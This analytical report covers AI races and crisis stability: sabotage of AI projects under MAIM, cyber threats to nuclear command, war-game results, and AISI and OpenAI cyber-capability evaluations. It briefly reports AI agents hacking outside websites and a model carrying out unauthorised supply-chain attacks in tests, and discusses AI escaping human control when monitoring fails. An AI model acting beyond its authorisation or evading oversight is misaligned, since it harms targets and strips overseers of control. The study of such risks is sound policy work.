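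Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened states might attack early anyway, and that agreed steps and inspections would make them less likely to misjudge. This is a reasonable defence of the inspections but a weaker one of the threat of sabotage, because a developer that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide its best work or publish false information about it.

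The original paper presents the threat of sabotage as leverage for demanding inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspections to detect the crossing. The state might have to threaten other targets first, and governments tend to resist blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could start with espionage alone and add inspections once the danger of an open race made both sides want them.

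### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could advance its AI in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A missile launch, by contrast, is unmistakable. MIRI expects AI to speed up its developers' research smoothly, so full automation may have no clear starting date. A model trained to write ordinary software may also be good at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities considerably after training.

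Hendrycks and Khoja reply that thousands of AI systems doing research by themselves would be recognisable, and that most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months or years to reach superintelligence. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But a blackout is obvious within minutes, even if no one defined the threshold beforehand, whereas a laboratory that handed its research over to AI might look much the same from outside.

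If a recursion took only days or weeks, rivals would have almost no time to respond. MIRI therefore prefers to draw the line earlier, such as at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could observe these activities more easily, but enforcing such a line would mean giving up many benefits of AI that nobody considers threatening.

### What sabotage could achieve

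AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe data centres that are too big and hot to bury easily, lax security at most laboratories, and a fragile supply chain for the best chips. A powerful state could block that supply for months or years.

MIRI accepts that attacks could slow an AI project but doubts that they could stop it. Developers track a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of the centrifuges at Natanz, and computers of different types, run by different companies, would be harder to disable together. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that these games are a small sample.

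Sabotage that slowed both programmes equally would lengthen the leader's lead. If the leading programme needs 24 more months and its rival needs 30, and sabotage cuts both to three-quarters of their speed, they will take 32 and 40 months. The lead grows from six months to eight, although both governments gain time to negotiate.

Unreliable sabotage also makes a poor deterrent. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr observed in their RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. It may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose the developer would gain 100 from success and lose 5 from failure, and sabotage would stop it with probability q. The expected value of carrying on is 100 × (1 − q) − 5 × q, so the threat of sabotage deters the developer only if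 q exceeds about 95%. If the attacker also threatened targets unrelated to AI, raising the developer's loss from failure to 50, the threshold would fall to about 67%.

An attacker can compensate for weak sabotage by threatening harsher punishment, but MIRI warns that this is much more likely to cause uncontrolled escalation. MIRI also says that cautious leaders might abandon their AI programme even at lower odds of successful sabotage, because they would not want to waste a huge investment.

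Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM needs to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable, but does not have to stop every project. Meanwhile, a determined developer would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it pressed on regardless, its rivals would learn something useful about its intentions, though perhaps only when their remaining options were all violent.

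### The danger of retaliation

The victim of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of warning as evidence that vague threats work, but if such a warning deters attacks on power grids, it may also deter attacks on AI projects. China might then accept the risk of American dominance rather than sabotage American projects and risk nuclear war.

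Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat of physical attack is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. His argument is weaker if the important computers are concentrated at a few very large sites, since destroying those would be a smaller task.

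Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as governments grasp what is at stake, they will come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney say attitudes are still far from that, because most people regard training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. Commercial data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, and an attack on the American or Chinese mainland would be far riskier.

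Secrecy could reduce the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fear of sabotage can deter a developer even if it never learns who attacked. But they also want early attacks to serve as warnings. A developer could not tell from an unexplained failure which line it had crossed or whom to negotiate with, so an attacker would have to choose between avoiding blame and giving a clear warning.

### When the leader can defeat sabotage

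The last condition, that both states keep their ability to observe and to sabotage, is the hardest to meet. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack. Even less advanced AI might weaken the threat of attack. Software that found intruders quickly could protect a training run from covert interference, and convincing false records could mislead a rival's spies. Neither would stop a missile, so the rival would lose its covert options first and might soon have to choose between open attack and doing nothing.

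An example shows why this encourages early action. Suppose state B thinks there is a 30% chance that state A's project will prove dangerous, in which case B would lose 100. Sabotage has an 80% chance of working, but B would lose 10 by attempting it, mainly through A's likely response. If B waits a year, it will know whether the project is dangerous and can attack only if it is.

Attacking now has an expected loss of 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 16. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × (10 + 0.2 × 100), or 9, so B should wait. The table shows how this changes if B expects to lose its ability to observe or to respond. All the figures are illustrative.

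| What B expects in a year | Loss if B attacks now | Loss if B waits |
|---|---|---|
| B can still see the danger, and sabotage still has an 80% chance of working | 16 | 9 |
| A's defences have cut that chance to 20% | 16 | 27 |
| Sabotage still works, but A can hide the danger from B half the time | 16 | 19.5 |
| A's defences have cut the chance to 20%, and any attack costs B 30 instead of 10 | 36 | 30 |

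In the second and third rows, B does better to attack at once, although it thinks the project is probably harmless. Such an attack would be preventive, since B does not think it is about to be attacked. If B could still see the danger, it would wait only if it expected sabotage a year later to have at least a 57% chance of working. In the last row, the cost of attacking is high enough that B waits even though its opportunity is disappearing. Cheap covert sabotage is therefore the kind B would be most tempted to use early.

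A state that expects a rival to sabotage its AI project may hurry to get past the period when sabotage would work, or hide the project. The rival will find either reaction alarming. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack and tries to attack first.

To prevent this, MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable. A would have to give up protection it also needs against criminals, terrorists and weaker states. It would also struggle to convince B that its AI would not find new ways to defend itself, because A's own developers might not know what the next model could do.

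### Whether protecting AI projects would calm a race

Mazarr, by contrast, favours protecting AI projects. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects, while each dispersed, defended and duplicated its own, so that rivals would have little to gain from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI development more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks.

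The disagreement is about what a protected AI project could do to a rival. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack make war less attractive, but they do not usually allow their owner to disarm the other side. If superintelligence would allow that, protecting the project building it would make the rival more desperate. Mazarr thinks superintelligence would not allow it. He expects progress to come in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and he expects turning discoveries into military strength to take years. In that case, the rival would have no single deadline for acting and could respond to each new capability as it appeared.

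Gradual progress would weaken the pressure to act preventively but might not remove it. AI could become much better at protecting a project from sabotage well before it mastered biology or military strategy, so a rival could lose its easiest way to stop that project while the eventual danger was still uncertain. Mazarr accepts that governments might act rashly if they believed, even mistakenly, in a sudden breakthrough, but he found little sign that American or Chinese officials thought this way.

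### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for RAND and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That fits the example above. A state that already has the best AI may be able to stop a rival's project with little effort or risk, while a state that has fallen behind has weaker means and more to fear from retaliation. The weaker state can foresee this, which gives it another reason to worry about the leader.

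The newsletter Import AI inferred from RAND's research that if belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, advisers who explain the technology to political leaders could add to the danger. Keeping leaders ignorant would also carry risks, since they might misread a rival's fear as a bluff.

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out at what point, and how, they would try to halt a Chinese AGI project. Stokes includes military strikes on data centres among the options if China came close to AGI first. Stokes also emphasises that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. A preventive attack would achieve less if that were hard to do.

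Stealing the leader's technology could be a less violent way to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or copy AGI if China gets it first. A state that expects to obtain the leader's model has less reason to destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Better security at the leading laboratories would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but could make some governments more desperate.

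### Damage to an AI project's safety systems

Sabotage might also cause the accident it was intended to prevent. The isolated test environment, logs and shutdown controls that keep an AI project safe may share computers, networks and power supplies with the model. An attack on the training run could corrupt the logs and cause developers to miss signs of dangerous behaviour. A partial power failure could stop the monitoring but leave the model running. A laboratory that lost months of work might also skip tests to catch up.

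This risk is speculative. There is no public case of state sabotage damaging an AI project's safety systems, and nobody has a sound basis for estimating how often it would happen. The evidence comes from related cases. The Triton malware accidentally stopped a safety controller at a Saudi refinery, Stuxnet switched off warnings at Natanz, and OpenAI's agents hacked into outside websites in 2026 without orders from any government. These cases make the danger plausible, but an advanced AI model may fail very differently from a refinery controller.

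Sabotaging a rival's AI project could increase the risk of an accident even if it made the project less likely to succeed. Suppose a reckless project has a 50% chance of completion and, if completed, a 10% chance that its AI escapes human control, for an overall risk of 5%. If sabotage cut the chance of completion to 30% but damaged the safety systems enough to double the chance of escape to 20%, the overall risk would rise to 6%.

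Cutting all power to a site would probably stop the model along with its safeguards, so in this respect an open attack could be safer than a subtle one. MAIM instead starts with covert interference and escalates to physical force, because covert interference is less likely to start a war. To spare the safety systems, the attacker would need detailed knowledge of the laboratory's equipment, which a state would be unlikely to have if it were acting early because it could no longer see inside a rival's project.

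## Secret capabilities and the reactions of threatened states

A state that secretly sabotages a rival's AI project cannot easily tell the rival how to avoid another attack. Similarly, in a nuclear crisis, a government that could block a rival's launch orders might want the rival to know, because the rival might then back down. But the rival could then look for the flaw and repair it.

### The cyber commitment problem

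*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes a "cyber commitment problem", in which a state cannot reveal a planned cyberattack to make a threat credible without helping its enemy to block the attack. Most military plans lose value when an enemy learns about them. Japan could not use its planned attack on Pearl Harbor as a threat, because the US Navy would have dispersed its ships. Nuclear weapons lose much less value when they are revealed. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Moscow and let satellites photograph its bases, since seeing a missile did not help anyone to stop it. Cyberattacks lose the most value. Stuxnet took years to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

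Gartzke and Lindsay argue that nuclear deterrence has worked partly because both sides could see roughly what a war would do to them. A secret ability to disable one side's weapons removes that shared understanding.

Suppose that A would gain 20 by prevailing in a crisis with B and would lose 50 if B's retaliation worked. A has secretly broken into B's command network and knows that retaliation has only a 0.3 chance of working. A's expected loss is 15, which is less than the 20 it hopes to gain, so it stands firm. B believes the chance is 0.9, which would give A an expected loss of 45. B therefore expects A to yield and stands firm too, and the two go to war even though both governments acted sensibly on their beliefs.

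If both had known the true figure, B would have expected A to stand firm and might have offered a concession. If the network had been sound, A would have yielded. A cannot settle the crisis by revealing its advantage, because B would then repair the network and restore the 0.9 chance of retaliation.

A could hint vaguely at its capability, but a state without one could do the same. Suppose B would gain 20 by standing firm if the hint is false and A yields, but lose 100 if the hint is true and A goes to war. Giving way is worth 0. If B thinks there is a 10% chance that the hint is true, standing firm is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8, so B ignores the hint. At 20%, standing firm is worth −4, and B gives way. When the stakes are this high, a hint can therefore work even if B thinks it is probably false, which also makes bluffing attractive. If many states bluffed, their rivals would soon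 take such hints less seriously.

A's own estimate also has to be right. In this example, A should stand firm only if retaliation has less than a 0.4 chance of working. If A believed the chance was 0.3 and it was really 0.5, A would go to war expecting to gain 5 when it should have expected to lose 5.

The outcome also depends on what B discovers. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the possibilities roughly as follows.

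| What B finds | B's network is sound | A has compromised B's network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely, because the two sides disagree about the balance of power |
| An intrusion it cannot fix | A can bluff, or B may fire first | A can demand concessions, or B may fire first |
| An intrusion it believes it has fixed | Mutual hostility may grow | The balance is restored, but mutual hostility may grow |

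The table includes false alarms, since B may believe it has found an intrusion that never happened. As in Lindsay's later work, described above, the greatest worry is an intrusion that nobody notices. Such an intrusion could also mislead allies, who might take risks while relying on a nuclear arsenal that no longer works.

### When a state might reveal what it can do

A state can sometimes reveal a secret capability without losing much of its advantage. Some malicious software is hard to remove, particularly if the attacker has hidden it in hardware, so a victim that learned about it might be unable to fix it before the crisis ended. The attacker could use that time to demand concessions. But the victim could go back on any deal once it had repaired its systems, and an attacker that expected this might prefer to strike.

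During the Cold War, the United States let the Soviet Union know that it could sink missile submarines and hit mobile launchers, but kept the important details secret. In their 2020 article *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and expects its rival to have trouble finding a countermeasure. A rival may need years to replace noisy submarines but only days to fix a flaw in its software.

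AI could change this calculation by quickly finding new flaws in a rival's network. A state could then reveal one flaw to prove its skill and keep the others for use. The rival would lose confidence in its whole network and would not know what to repair. This might reduce the risk of a war caused by the state's secret advantage, but it would give the rival a strong reason to take precautions, some of them dangerous.

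### Doubt as a restraint on attackers

Doubt can also discourage the attacker. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help states deceive each other at least as much as it helps them observe each other. A government that suspected its rival of feeding it false data would struggle to trust a plan for a disarming strike. In the example above, suppose A could not tell whether its access to B's network was real or a trap. If A thought B's retaliation was equally likely to have a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance of working, the average chance would be 0.5 and A's expected loss would be 25, so A would yield.

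Deception is risky for the defender too, because a state that fills its rival's sensors with false information may also hide signs that it wants peace. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and that this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983. A modern system with the same weakness could raise a false alarm over decoys that a rival had deployed purely for protection.

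A state that doubts its own ability to retaliate may also have reason to wait, since weapons that might not fire are a poor basis for starting a war. But the same doubt gives it a reason to take precautions.

### What a threatened state can do

The most familiar precaution is dispersal, which means sending submarines to sea and missile trucks out of their garrisons. It looks like preparation for an attack, and it gives more weapons to crews who are tired, far from headquarters and relying on radio.

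A larger arsenal takes years to build, and the rival is likely to build more weapons in response. Like dispersal, a larger arsenal does little against an attack that blocks the launch order.

Launch on warning is quicker to adopt, but it makes a state depend on a warning system that the rival may have tampered with. In September 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the warning was a computer error and did not pass it on.

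The risk of a mistaken launch grows quickly as officers have less time to check alarms. If there is a 10% chance of a serious false alarm each year, and officers recognise 99% of such alarms as false, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1% a year, or about 3% over 30 years. If officers with less time recognised only 90%, the chance would be 1% a year, or about 26% over 30 years.

Pre-delegating launch authority to commanders would still allow retaliation if an attack blocked the order to launch. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances. If a government gave it to 20 commanders in a crisis, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of firing by mistake or without good reason, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2%.

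Britain limits this risk by making the delegation conditional. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, and each submarine carries its copy in a safe. The commander opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. These "letters of last resort" are secret, so an enemy that killed the prime minister could not count on escaping retaliation. A submarine at sea is also hard to find, which gives its commander days to find out what has happened. The arrangement is still vulnerable to an attack on communications, because a commander who had lost contact would have to judge whether the attack had destroyed the government or only its transmitters.

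Perimeter, the Soviet system described earlier, used sensors to help make that judgement but left the final decision to an officer in a bunker. A government that trusts such a system has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because it expects retaliation to follow even if it is destroyed. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could not deter an American attack. Gartzke and Lindsay illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone.

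Full automation would remove the officer as well, leaving no one to hesitate before retaliating, even after a false alarm. It would also give an attacker a new target, since breaking into the system could stop retaliation or set it off. A few American analysts have nevertheless called for a US equivalent of Perimeter because they fear that new weapons will leave leaders too little time to respond.

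### The International Crisis War Game

These arguments concern situations that have never occurred, so researchers have used games to see how people reason about them. In the largest, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players worked through a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. The game was run in 12 sessions, including some in Thailand, Norway and Argentina. About 70% of the players were American and more than half were senior professionals, but only 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

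Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State". In the first scenario, an equally powerful neighbour, "Other State", stirred up an uprising in a disputed region, seized the region and threatened to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Each team chose from a list of 16 actions and wrote a plan. The data cover 115 teams in the first scenario but only 97 in the second, because some sessions stopped after the first.

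The researchers randomly gave each team one of four combinations of intelligence. Some teams had an exploit, a cyberattack that would probably succeed and would stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that Other State had the same kind of exploit against them. Others were in both situations, or neither.

| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
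|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had an exploit and was itself vulnerable | 38% | About 22% | 92% | 11% |
| It had an exploit and was not vulnerable | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| It was vulnerable and had no exploit | 28% | None supplied | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | None supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, nine of the 97 teams did, and all nine had the exploit. About half the teams had it, so if it had made no difference, the chance that all nine would have it would have been roughly one in 500. The difference between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence, because it represents only two or three teams.

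The share of teams that went on nuclear alert rose from 33% in the first scenario to 81% in the second. In the second scenario, almost 90% of teams with an exploit went on alert, while teams with a vulnerability but no exploit were the least likely to do so. A simple "use it or lose it" theory would predict the opposite. Many vulnerable players said they held back because their own weapons might not work. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

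The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned such strikes without it. Many players thought a cyberattack was less likely to escalate the war because it was covert.

Being vulnerable also deterred some teams from using their own exploit in the first scenario. Vulnerable teams used theirs about half as often as teams that felt safe. That restraint disappeared once Other State had invaded. Several teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability then used the exploit quickly, to buy time before Other State could attack.

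Some vulnerable teams took precautions that were more worrying than their attitude to nuclear weapons. Some gave lower commanders authority to launch, and some wanted to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command network succeeded, even if there had been no nuclear attack, and planned to tell Other State. Announcing this policy could deter a cyberattack, but it would also mean that a computer fault mistaken for an attack could start a nuclear war.

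### Confidence or overconfidence

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. Part of their evidence is that teams relied on the exploit, but those teams may just have believed the researchers, who had told them it would probably work. The researchers reply that players took the exploit more seriously than the vulnerability, although the players were given nearly identical descriptions of both.

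The teams without an exploit provide better evidence. Just over 30% of them still included a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command in their second plan, often as a central part, although nobody had told them that such an attack was possible or likely to succeed. Having a nuclear expert did not clearly make teams less likely to use nuclear weapons. Six of the 48 teams with an expert used them in the second scenario, compared with three of the 49 without one, though the numbers are too small to show that experts were more aggressive.

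These results fit only part of the theory of the cyber commitment problem. Players with a secret advantage became more willing to take risks, as Gartzke and Lindsay expected. But the theory also depends on a second government that does not know it is weak and refuses to give way, and the game had no live opponent. The game also could not test the case Gartzke and Lindsay feared most, because every vulnerable team knew it was vulnerable.

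### Schneider's reassessment

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, proposed a theory about how states build their networks. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker can do great damage by disabling one hub. A network of many small, well-connected parts is harder to disable, though it is usually slower, more expensive or more complicated.

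She argues that a deliberate first strike is most tempting when a rival has a few large hubs that serve only its nuclear forces, because the attacker can be confident about its target. If those hubs also handle conventional operations, the main risk is that an attacker damages nuclear command unintentionally. Networks with many small, shared parts are the most likely to cause accidents, since nobody fully understands them. Separating nuclear from conventional systems, as is usually advised, therefore makes an unintended attack less likely but gives an attacker a clearer target unless the nuclear network has many parts.

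Modern warning networks draw on so many sensors that disabling one achieves little, but they increasingly send the data to a few large processing centres. Schneider doubts that a cyberattack could disable such a centre for long. She is more concerned about false data, especially where officers rely on algorithms they do not understand, because a small manipulation could destroy their trust in the whole system.

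Schneider therefore considers an accident more likely than a deliberate nuclear attack. In her account, fear of cyberattack leads a government to put its forces on alert and pre-delegate authority, and a later fault or minor intrusion then causes a mistake. The war game supports the first half, because some vulnerable teams chose to pre-delegate. It provides no evidence about how often a mistake would follow, because nothing went wrong after the teams submitted their plans. The 2026 article reports no new games, so its ranking of the dangers rests mainly on reasoning about networks.

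A later series of war games could in principle test some of these ideas. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* varied the structure of the early-warning network in one set of games and the cyber vulnerability of nuclear weapons platforms in another. The archive record describes this design but includes no results. One session, held at the Hoover Institution in February 2023, was part of a wider effort to compare how people from different countries respond to the same crisis.

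A player briefing from the Hoover Institution (2023) includes what appears to be a sample plan to put nuclear forces on alert, pre-delegate launch authority and attack satellites connected to early warning. Examples help players fill in a form, but they may also suggest actions that players would not have thought of, which matters if the game is meant to measure how often people choose those actions.

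### Would automating retaliation work as a threat?

A state that automates its nuclear forces may hope to frighten its rivals as well as to protect itself. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people on the receiving end of such a threat would react by asking British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In one version, President Putin gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In others, he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, and either kept the decision for himself or handed it to an AI system.

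The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. In the first survey, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Automating the threat raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by a further 12 percentage points, and that of an accidental launch by 13 points. In the second survey, which used milder wording, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

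The MPs were less swayed by the threats. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the ordinary nuclear threat and 39% after the automated one. The last two figures are too close to show a real difference. Yet MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

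This gives governments some reason to automate, but the experiment made the threat unusually easy to believe. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find it hard to prove this without exposing the software to attack, so automated retaliation has its own commitment problem. The explicit threats also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a state that frightened its rival in one crisis might face a better-armed rival in the next.

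The study also involved a state using automation to protect a conquest. It did not test how people would react if a state automated its forces because it feared a disarming attack. They might find that less aggressive, or they might be more alarmed because a frightened state could be more likely to make a mistake.

### What games and surveys can show

War games are most useful for comparing groups. Schneider and colleagues varied only the cyber intelligence, so they could attribute differences between teams to it with some confidence. The written plans show how players justified their decisions, which a count of outcomes would not. Games can also reveal options that theorists have neglected, such as authorising nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack.

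The wargames cannot show how likely a nuclear war is. The 9% of teams that used nuclear weapons had spent about three hours on an invented crisis that the designers had taken to the brink. Real leaders would have more advice and far more to lose, which might make them more cautious, but they might also be exhausted and terrified in a way players are not. The exploit was also a worst case, since Schneider and colleagues say that one so powerful is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised command system with very few backups.

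The two states in the game were equally strong, but many theorists expect the most dangerous crises to involve unequal states. When the researchers asked players to imagine a stronger or weaker opponent, at least 40% said they would have used cyber operations more in either case. Players were only predicting their own behavior, and they did not have to act on their answers.

Few of these studies tested AI directly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran simulations in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. It randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the variation had no observable effect on their strategy. Players in the larger game reacted strongly to a specific weapon that they expected to work, so players may care less about a rival's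 general progress in AI than about what that AI can do to their forces. But the two games differed in too many other ways to be sure, and in 2023 few players could have had much experience of what advanced AI could do.

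## How to assess whether an AI capability is destabilising

An assessment should be as specific as the exploit in the war game, because a government can't tell from a phrase like "advanced cyber capability" which of its systems could fail or what would happen next. The six steps below start with a named system and end with the rival's likely reaction.

| Step | What the assessor estimates | Who has the best evidence |
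|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the function | What could fail, how, and for how long | The state that operates the system |
| 2. Measure the AI | What it can do in tests | Developers and government testers |
| 3. Allow for countermeasures | How likely the function is to fail when it matters | The defender knows its backups, the attacker knows its access |
| 4. Convert to retaliation | How many weapons could still strike back | Nuclear planners on both sides |
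| 5. Estimate beliefs | What the rival knows, suspects or wrongly assumes | Intelligence agencies |
| 6. Predict the reaction | What the rival would do about it | The rival's leaders, who may not have decided |

An outside researcher can do a rough version of every step. A government with good intelligence could do the first four much better but would still be partly guessing about the last two.

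### Naming the function

The assessor should write down what might fail, whether the failure would be loss, delay, falsification or doubt, and how long it would last. For example, "AI could delay confirmation of a missile warning by 12 minutes" is much better than "AI could attack satellites", which is too vague to check, because it identifies particular equipment and the length of the delay.

Budgets, manuals and official testimony show roughly how a command system fits together. The operator has the detailed plans but may not know every connection. Entanglement is the most likely source of error, since an assessor might class a radio network as conventional when it also carries nuclear launch orders.

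The list should also cover systems the AI could reach without being told to. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. These attacks reach a target through its suppliers. A state that aimed such a model at one function might damage another.

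### Public tests of cyber capability

Most public evidence for the second step comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. AISI's earlier tests included "capture the flag" puzzles. These suited AISI because it often has only a short time with a model before release, as a staff member explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Ranges test whether a model can plan and carry out a long series of steps.

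| Range | Design | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with no active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs in April, 6 of 10 in May with a newer version. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system, with no active defenders | No model by the end of April. Newer Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in May |
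| Zero Energy | Attack on a company network with strong security and no planted route in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and in AISI's April tests it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which notes that models start both of the older ranges with access to the network.

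In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range that represents a research company with separate corporate, management and research networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), a model had to obtain an administrator's credential on the research network without hints. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts only 11 GPT-6 Astra runs because an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth.

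These are small samples. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a rate as low as 74%, far too low for a disarming strike. To show a rate of at least 99%, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row. At $168 a run, that would cost only about $50,000, so the obstacle for an attacker is getting an accurate copy of the rival's network to test on.

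### OpenAI's Critical level

Developers also set their own danger thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. For cybersecurity, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
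- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Astra reaching this level. On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached it, the first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI wrote a new test using 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that it could release the model with stronger safeguards, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

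Outside test results are more mixed. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. It did not successfully attack any "fully hardened targets". However, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision. These assessments may differ partly because "hardened" can describe anything from a well-designed web browser to a guarded military network.

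The Critical level measures a model's skill, not whether a particular state can get that model into a rival's warning system. A model reaching that level can therefore trigger an assessment of crisis stability but cannot replace one.

### Who could have the capability

An assessor also needs to know who could use a model like this. Lohn distinguishes between AI advances whose owners control access to them, those whose owners have only partial control, and those that have spread freely. Models like this may soon spread freely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, expects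 downloadable models comparable to Astra during 2027.

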